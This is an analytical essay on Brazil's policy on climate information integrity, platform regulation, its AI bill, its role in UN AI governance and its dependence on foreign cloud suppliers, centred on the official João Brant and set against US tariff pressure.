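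In June 2025 Cannes Lions, the advertising industry's festival, listed Brant as a speaker on the risks and opportunities of climate information for advertisers. According to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #19 Strengthening Information Integrity on Climate Change* (2025), Harriet Kingaby of the Conscious Advertising Network told that month's Internet Governance Forum that only about 41 cents of each dollar spent on digital advertising reaches a publisher. Brands often can't see where their advertisements appear, she said, so they can fund climate disinformation without knowing it. In Brazil, civil society groups later wrote a letter of commitment for the industry with advice from the government, and the national associations of advertisers and advertising agencies supported it.

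The initiative's membership grew from seven countries to 15 in about a year. Brazil put the first $1 million into the fund, whose first call drew about 500 proposals from 93 countries and funded ten. More than 300 others were eligible, according to the Global Initiative for Information Integrity on Climate Change's *Contributions to the COP 30 Presidency Roadmap for Halting and Reversing Deforestation*, so the fund lacks money rather than projects.

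The Global Initiative for Information Integrity on Climate Change launched its *Declaration on Information Integrity on Climate Change* at COP30 on 12 November 2025. The signatories pledged to promote accurate climate information in line with human rights law, support a diverse and financially sustainable media, and adopt policies on advertising transparency. They also pledged to protect people who report on or research climate issues, and to work to include information integrity in the climate talks' programme on education and public participation. They called on governments to fund research, especially in developing countries, and to ask technology companies to examine whether their platforms' design damages climate information. The declaration contains no deadlines, reporting duties or requests to remove content.

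*Countries launch declaration at COP30 to tackle climate misinformation* (Sinimbú, 2025) reported 11 signatories at the launch, but the declaration's published text names 13: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Canada, Chile, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Uruguay. The co-chairs' submission lists 24 countries and the European Union, and by June 2026 COP30's organisers counted 26 countries and the EU.

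Most of the 24 are European. The list includes no African country, and Morocco and the United Kingdom are missing although both belong to the initiative. Brazil has built real support for the idea, but so far much more among rich democracies than among the developing countries it wants to have a larger say.

All the parties to the UN climate convention negotiated the COP30 decision known as the Belém Mutirão, so it has broader backing than the declaration. It was also the first decision under the convention to include information integrity, which probably makes it the bigger diplomatic gain.

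### Who decides what is reliable

Brant's position on PL 2630 was that no government body should rule on individual posts. Most of the Belém declaration is consistent with that, because an official can protect a journalist, publish deforestation data or ask a platform to open its records to researchers without judging whether a post is true.

Other parts of his office's work do require such a judgement. Brant's slides include a rule to keep government advertising off digital media that promote illegal content or disinformation. Without such a rule, public money could pay for lies. But somebody has to decide which sites qualify, and a government could use the rule to punish hostile ones. The slides also mention 20 technical notes for the Attorney General's office for the defence of democracy, work that brings the secretariat close to particular disputes.

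Secom's role in this work is awkward because it also promotes the government's policies. In São Paulo, Pimenta cited Brasil Contra Fake, the government's own campaign against false claims, among his examples of Brazil's efforts, and he spoke of giving citizens accurate information about the government. At the Brasília launch, Brant included "the legitimacy of public actions and public policies" among the things at stake. A government is entitled to correct a lie about its vaccination programme, but disputing the legitimacy of its policies is the opposition's job, and Brant's phrase makes it easier to treat that dispute as an information problem.

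A research review cited by the initiative's co-chairs found that campaigns now attack the cost, effectiveness and fairness of climate solutions more than the science. Climate ought to be the easiest case because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change provides a scientific reference that no single government controls, but the panel can't settle whether a particular Brazilian law is fair, and the government is one side of that argument. According to COP30's *Brazil Presents Pioneering Model for Combating Climate Disinformation at International Webinar*, an environment ministry official cited the debates over Brazilian environmental legislation as an example when discussing the chapter's work against disinformation. The research review also listed governments among the actors that deliberately spread misleading climate claims.

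Marrin Muhammed, a researcher who spoke at the Internet Governance Forum in December 2024, objected to the concept of information integrity. She thought much of the discussion divided information too simply into trustworthy and untrustworthy, and focused on supplying more of the trustworthy kind. In many regions, she said, censorship and criminalisation have left whole groups with little chance to produce information. Santos saw a similar problem in the UN's call for independent, free and plural media, because Brazilian outlets that spread disinformation could claim all three labels. Santos would rather defend journalism as a practice, including community and alternative journalism, which at least gives people judging reliability some working methods to examine.

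Defenders of the concept reply that leaving platforms alone isn't neutral, since they already decide what people see. Agência Pública's *In the G20, Brazil lists “information integrity” as a principle* (2024) argued that organising a reliable information environment is neither censorship nor manipulation and would give citizens more rights. It also acknowledged that the São Paulo conference had ignored how many Brazilians disagree. The defenders' argument supports transparency rules, but it doesn't justify letting a ministry decide which of its critics are reliable.

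Nina Santos, Brant's deputy, who apparently wrote the critical study, presented Brazil's chapter at the webinar. The chapter has a steering committee of ministries and a separate network of more than 130 civil society organisations. The network could be a real check if its members are free to investigate the government that convened them. A published finding against a misleading climate claim by a Brazilian ministry would be a good sign.

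## The case for developing countries' participation in platform and AI governance

The letter that Brant read in Paris also sets out Brazil's case for giving developing countries a larger say. Lula da Silva wrote that they should take part in the data economy "as agents and not only as data exporters", and should do more than passively consume content. He also asked for universal internet access and for the education and skills to use the internet well.

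The phrase "data exporters" compares data to a raw material. When someone in Recife watches videos, a company abroad records what she watched, uses the record to improve its recommendations, and sells Brazilian shops advertising aimed at her. Brazil supplies the input and buys the finished product. The comparison is imperfect because data, unlike iron ore, can be copied without giving up the original. Brazil could in principle use the same records itself, but it often has neither access to them nor companies that could use them.

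### The argument and its sources

The full argument, pieced together from several people's statements, starts from the claim that a few companies and countries control digital markets. Lula made this claim in the letter Brant delivered. It is easy to support for platforms. In *Câmara aprova projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais*, the Câmara dos Deputados named five American companies, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Alphabet and Microsoft, as large enough to fall under a new digital markets bill. Political power over AI is concentrated too. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping ruled out regulating AI when they met in late September 2026, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

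The next premise is that the harms fall on countries that had no part in shaping the technology. Lula came close to saying this when he described the 8 January attack and the harm to vulnerable people, but he didn't compare rich countries with poor ones. Brant's remark to Planalto that the whole world suffers "in the same way" is hard to reconcile with the idea that developing countries suffer more. But the argument doesn't depend on that idea, only on the principle that people affected by a decision should have some say in it and the fact that companies in California make decisions that affect Brazilians.

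The claim that states bargain weakly on their own comes mainly from people other than Brant. *Big Tech and US Tariff Policy* (2026), by the Latin American digital rights group Derechos Digitales, quotes its co-executive director, Jamila Venturini, as saying that the threat of US tariffs leads to "widespread legislative self-censorship". Leitão (2026), in *Após agro, Bíblia e bala, Congresso ganha a bancada das big techs*, argued that acting with the Europeans, in the G20 and at the UN, would give Brazil strength it would hardly have alone. Brant has made the milder claim that domestic solutions must be combined with global ones.

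The conclusion is that developing countries need a say in the rules, as well as their own capacity. Lula asked for both in the letter, describing the first as international coordination and the second as "autonomy".

The argument is weakest where it infers that countries need a voice at the UN because they bargain weakly alone. Countries gain strength by acting together only if each is willing to accept some harm to itself when another comes under pressure. Neither UNESCO's Guidelines nor the Compact contains such a commitment. If the United States put tariffs on Brazil for enforcing a rule that UNESCO recommends, no other government would be obliged to help. Brazil could defend the rule by citing an international standard, but that would give it little protection in a trade dispute.

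### A seat, freedom to regulate, and capacity

People who make this case often conflate a seat in negotiations, freedom to regulate at home, and technological capacity. Suppose a Brazilian regulator wants to know whether a platform's recommendation system spreads calls to violence. A seat in negotiations helps Brazil get a requirement for this kind of disclosure into an international standard. Freedom to regulate means Brazil can fine a company that refuses to disclose the information, without another government punishing Brazil for it. Capacity means the regulator has engineers who can understand the company's records and computers to analyse them.

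A country can have a seat in international forums without having a cloud industry or the freedom to regulate. Brazil belongs to the G20 and had a seat at the G7 in 2026, but that doesn't give it a cloud industry. A seat can even reduce a country's freedom to regulate, because a government that agrees to common rules accepts limits on the rules it can make itself.

In his September 2026 interview with Bitencourt, Brant described how the government had resisted US demands, which amounts to claiming the freedom to regulate. He also defended what the interview calls the pillars of digital sovereignty. He said that digital sovereignty goes "far beyond the regulatory agenda", so he wants more than the freedom to regulate, probably technological capacity. His slides and his G20 work, which he designed partly to supply multilateral talks with expert analysis, are better evidence than the interview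 that he wants a seat in negotiations.

Brazil has come under considerable pressure. In July 2025 Trump announced a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods. His stated reasons included a supposed trade deficit, the trial of former president Jair Bolsonaro and the Supreme Court's rulings on platforms' liability, according to Public Citizen, a US consumer group that campaigns against the large technology companies. Public Citizen concluded that Trump was promoting those companies' deregulatory agenda and protecting an ally. The United States in fact sells Brazil more than it buys. Because Trump also cited Bolsonaro's trial, it is impossible to say how much of the tariff was a punishment for platform rules.

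A month later Trump threatened steep tariffs on countries that regulate or tax American technology companies. According to The Brazilian Report's *Trump's new red line is a risk for Brazil*, Lula responded by appearing with his cabinet in caps that read "Brazil belongs to Brazilians".

The companies themselves wanted Brazil to push back against the Supreme Court's liability ruling, offer generous incentives for data centres and promise not to tax digital services, according to the news channel Globonews, cited in Tech Policy Press' *Trump's attack on Brazil's sovereignty may backfire on US tech firms*. The article added that a representative of the US commerce secretary had apparently joined one of the companies' meetings with Vice-President Geraldo Alckmin. Brant may not have had exactly these demands in mind, but he clearly disagrees with the first, because in the interview he counted the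 ruling among the successes of the past four years. Brazil was more accommodating on data centres. In September 2025, Lula issued a temporary measure giving them tax incentives on the same day he signed ECA Digital.

That day he also sent Congress the digital markets bill, PL 4675/2025, which Secom had helped the finance and justice ministries draft. The bill creates a unit in Cade, Brazil's competition authority, to examine companies with more than R$50 billion in global revenue or R$5 billion in Brazil. Cade's tribunal could then impose special obligations on those it finds systemically important. Leitão reported on 23 November 2026 that twenty Republican members of the US Congress had asked the White House to make the bill a priority in every trade negotiation with Brazil. By then deputies had taken the bill off the Chamber's agenda more than once. The Chamber passed it on 3 December,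 and it now goes to the Senate.

The pressure has slowed Brazil down but hasn't stopped it from regulating. Much of the resistance is also domestic, and a seat at the UN does not win over the voters who elect deputies opposed to regulation. Leitão describes a group of deputies aligned with the platforms, including Nikolas Ferreira, who celebrated one postponement as a defeat for the "state interfering in the platforms".

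### Brant's views on AI

In his March 2024 slides, Brant treated AI mainly as an added difficulty in the problems he already worked on. He wrote that generative AI increases the scale of disinformation "exponentially", though he gave no measurement, and that governments lacked adequate tools to respond. He wanted a strategy that combined regulation, education and other public policies, and an institution able to carry it out.

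He was most specific about synthetic media, meaning images, audio and video that a machine has generated or altered. To combat their use for political and financial manipulation, he proposed seals, watermarks and provenance records. A watermark is a signal that the generating system hides in the image or sound for software to detect. A provenance record is information attached to the file about who made it, the tool they used and any later edits. Both help honest publishers show where a picture came from, but they do less against dishonest ones. Taking a screenshot removes the attached record, and someone making a fake can choose a system that adds no watermark, so a picture without either may still be fake.

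Brant also listed AI's economic effect on people who produce content, which relates to his concern for public-interest journalism. If a chatbot uses a newspaper's reporting to answer a question, the reader may never visit the newspaper, which then loses the advertising or subscription revenue that pays for the reporting.

Brant went slightly beyond false information by discussing financial manipulation and the income of content producers, and he mentioned risks to individual rights in general terms. He didn't discuss surveillance, biased decisions about jobs or credit, or the danger that very capable AI systems cause catastrophic harm or escape human control. A presentation on information integrity wouldn't necessarily cover these subjects, so leaving them out doesn't mean he thinks they are unimportant.

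Brant called PL 2338, Brazil's AI bill, an opportunity, and wanted it to recognise information integrity as a value. The bill sorts AI systems by risk, with stricter duties for the riskier ones, and also deals with copyright. The Senate passed it in December 2024, after taking social networks' recommendation systems off the list of high-risk uses. Their listing had been the part of the bill closest to Brant's work on platforms.

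The bill has been in the Chamber ever since. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, made a vote conditional on agreement with the Senate, and the deputy in charge of the text, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still writing his report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*. Congress's advisory council on communication was still waiting for the committee's report in August, when it held a debate on journalism and copyright. Secom sent its deputy secretary, Marina Pita, to that debate, according to Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026), so Brant is not the only person who speaks for the office on AI. By October the Chamber had attached 37 other proposals to the bill. Leitão wrote in late November that the platforms' strategy was to delay the vote for as long as possible, then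 strip down the text and leave the difficult subjects to later regulation.

### The UN's AI bodies and the G7

In the Compact, governments promised to create two UN bodies on AI, and the General Assembly set their terms in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, but it doesn't tell governments what to do. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two can have the same nationality. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting where governments and others discuss policy. Both bodies are limited to non-military AI, and neither can make rules.

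The UN chose the panel's members from more than 2,600 candidates. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who had been on the speakers' list for Brazil's São Paulo conference. In its preliminary report, published about a week before the first Dialogue, the panel found that safeguards were not keeping up with the technology.

The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. TeleSíntese's *ONU inicia diálogo global sobre governança da IA* (2026) reported that consultations since January had produced more than 1,500 written contributions. Governments put capacity-building first, while companies, researchers and civil society gave more weight to safety, transparency, accountability and human oversight. In more than 500 contributions, participants asked for the Dialogue to continue after its first session.

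The governments' ranking fits the last part of Lula's letter well, but it is a total for all of them, so it doesn't show what Brazil asked for in Geneva. Regulation, Brant's main interest, is not at the top. A government with no AI industry and few specialists may reasonably want training and computers before oversight. It may also find capacity building easier to agree on, because training officials doesn't restrict anyone.

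Brazil made clearer requests three weeks earlier, at the G7 summit in Évian. According to Agência Gov, Lula asked for more inclusive global governance and for regulation of the digital environment, which he called "central" to protecting fundamental rights. He listed AI-related harms including autonomous weapons, disinformation, sexual images of women and children, and worse working conditions, a much wider list than Brant's in 2024. He also wanted to include the large technology companies he sought to regulate, calling their involvement indispensable. The UN's new bodies can take up most of the harms he listed, but not autonomous weapons.

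### Who would still be left out

Brazil is unusual among developing countries in having a large market, a big diplomatic service and regular invitations to richer countries' discussions. Its participation doesn't give countries such as Togo a seat, and a 40-member panel leaves most of the UN's 193 member states without a national on it. Civil society groups have a similar problem. They can send written contributions, but governments don't have to act on them, and during the Compact's final negotiations these groups struggled even to see the current draft.

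Defenders of the UN process can reply that the alternatives are worse. The G7's members decide which outsiders to invite, and Trump and Xi invited no outsiders. An annual UN meeting with regional and online consultations is at least open to every government, and is much cheaper for a small one than following several groups. This is a good reply about access but doesn't establish much about influence, because a small country's delegate can attend the Dialogue and still have no effect on which models a company in California releases.

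Other critics worry that governments would gain too much power. In Brazil this complaint is often partisan. In *Plano de Lula promete mais regulação das redes*, for example, Desideri (2026) called the digital sovereignty body proposed in Lula's programme for 2027 to 2030 a "soviet". The worry has a better basis in the Geneva consultations, where governments ranked capacity above the oversight and accountability that other groups stressed. If only governments decided, they would probably pay less attention to the controls that also protect people from governments.

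Brazil has a partial answer to this. CGI.br has given groups outside government a say in internet policy for decades, and the Chamber added an advisory council of academics and NGOs to the digital markets bill. The bill's criteria for choosing companies are also economic, such as market power and control of data, and don't concern what users post, so Ferreira's warning that it opens the way to censorship is weak. But the new council can only advise, and Lula's demand that governments coordinate regulation "multilaterally" doesn't guarantee anyone else a part in the decision.

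### Foreign suppliers

Brazil's sovereignty policy may also leave the country dependent on the companies it wants to control. Queiroz (2026) reports in *Governo já opera mais de 300 sistemas de IA* that the state company Serpro is preparing a Brazilian cloud that could go on using foreign technology. The government already runs more than 300 AI systems in 78 public bodies and is developing another 600, so its needs are growing quickly. Keeping the servers in Brazil would help with some risks, such as a cut in international connections, but it wouldn't stop a foreign supplier from raising prices or withdrawing software. US law can also oblige an American supplier to hand over data it controls, wherever the data are stored.

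Nassif (2026), in *Exclusivo*, is more hopeful and describes Brazil as on its way to owning a sovereign cloud. He notes that Esther Dweck found fragile infrastructure and public data scattered across commercial clouds when she became minister for public management. Görgen (2026), in *Regular é insuficiente sem indústria digital*, argues that regulating the platforms' market power and building a digital industry are parts of one project. This is close to Brant's remark about going beyond regulation. Freedom to regulate isn't enough, because a government that can't replace a supplier will hesitate to fine it.

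Whether Brazil could change suppliers at a bearable cost is a more realistic test than complete independence. Even rich countries import chips and software, and digital sovereignty in the sense used here requires only some control. The Rede pela Soberania Digital, a civil society network, proposed ten commitments along these lines for election candidates in August 2026. Queiroz (2026), in *Decálogo leva à eleição proposta para reduzir dependência tecnológica do Brasil*, reports that the network wants the country to identify, measure and reduce its dependence, for example through free software in government purchasing, national control of critical data and less lock-in to single suppliers. Much of the measuring remains to be done, since Dweck admitted in November that the government doesn't know about some of its own databases.
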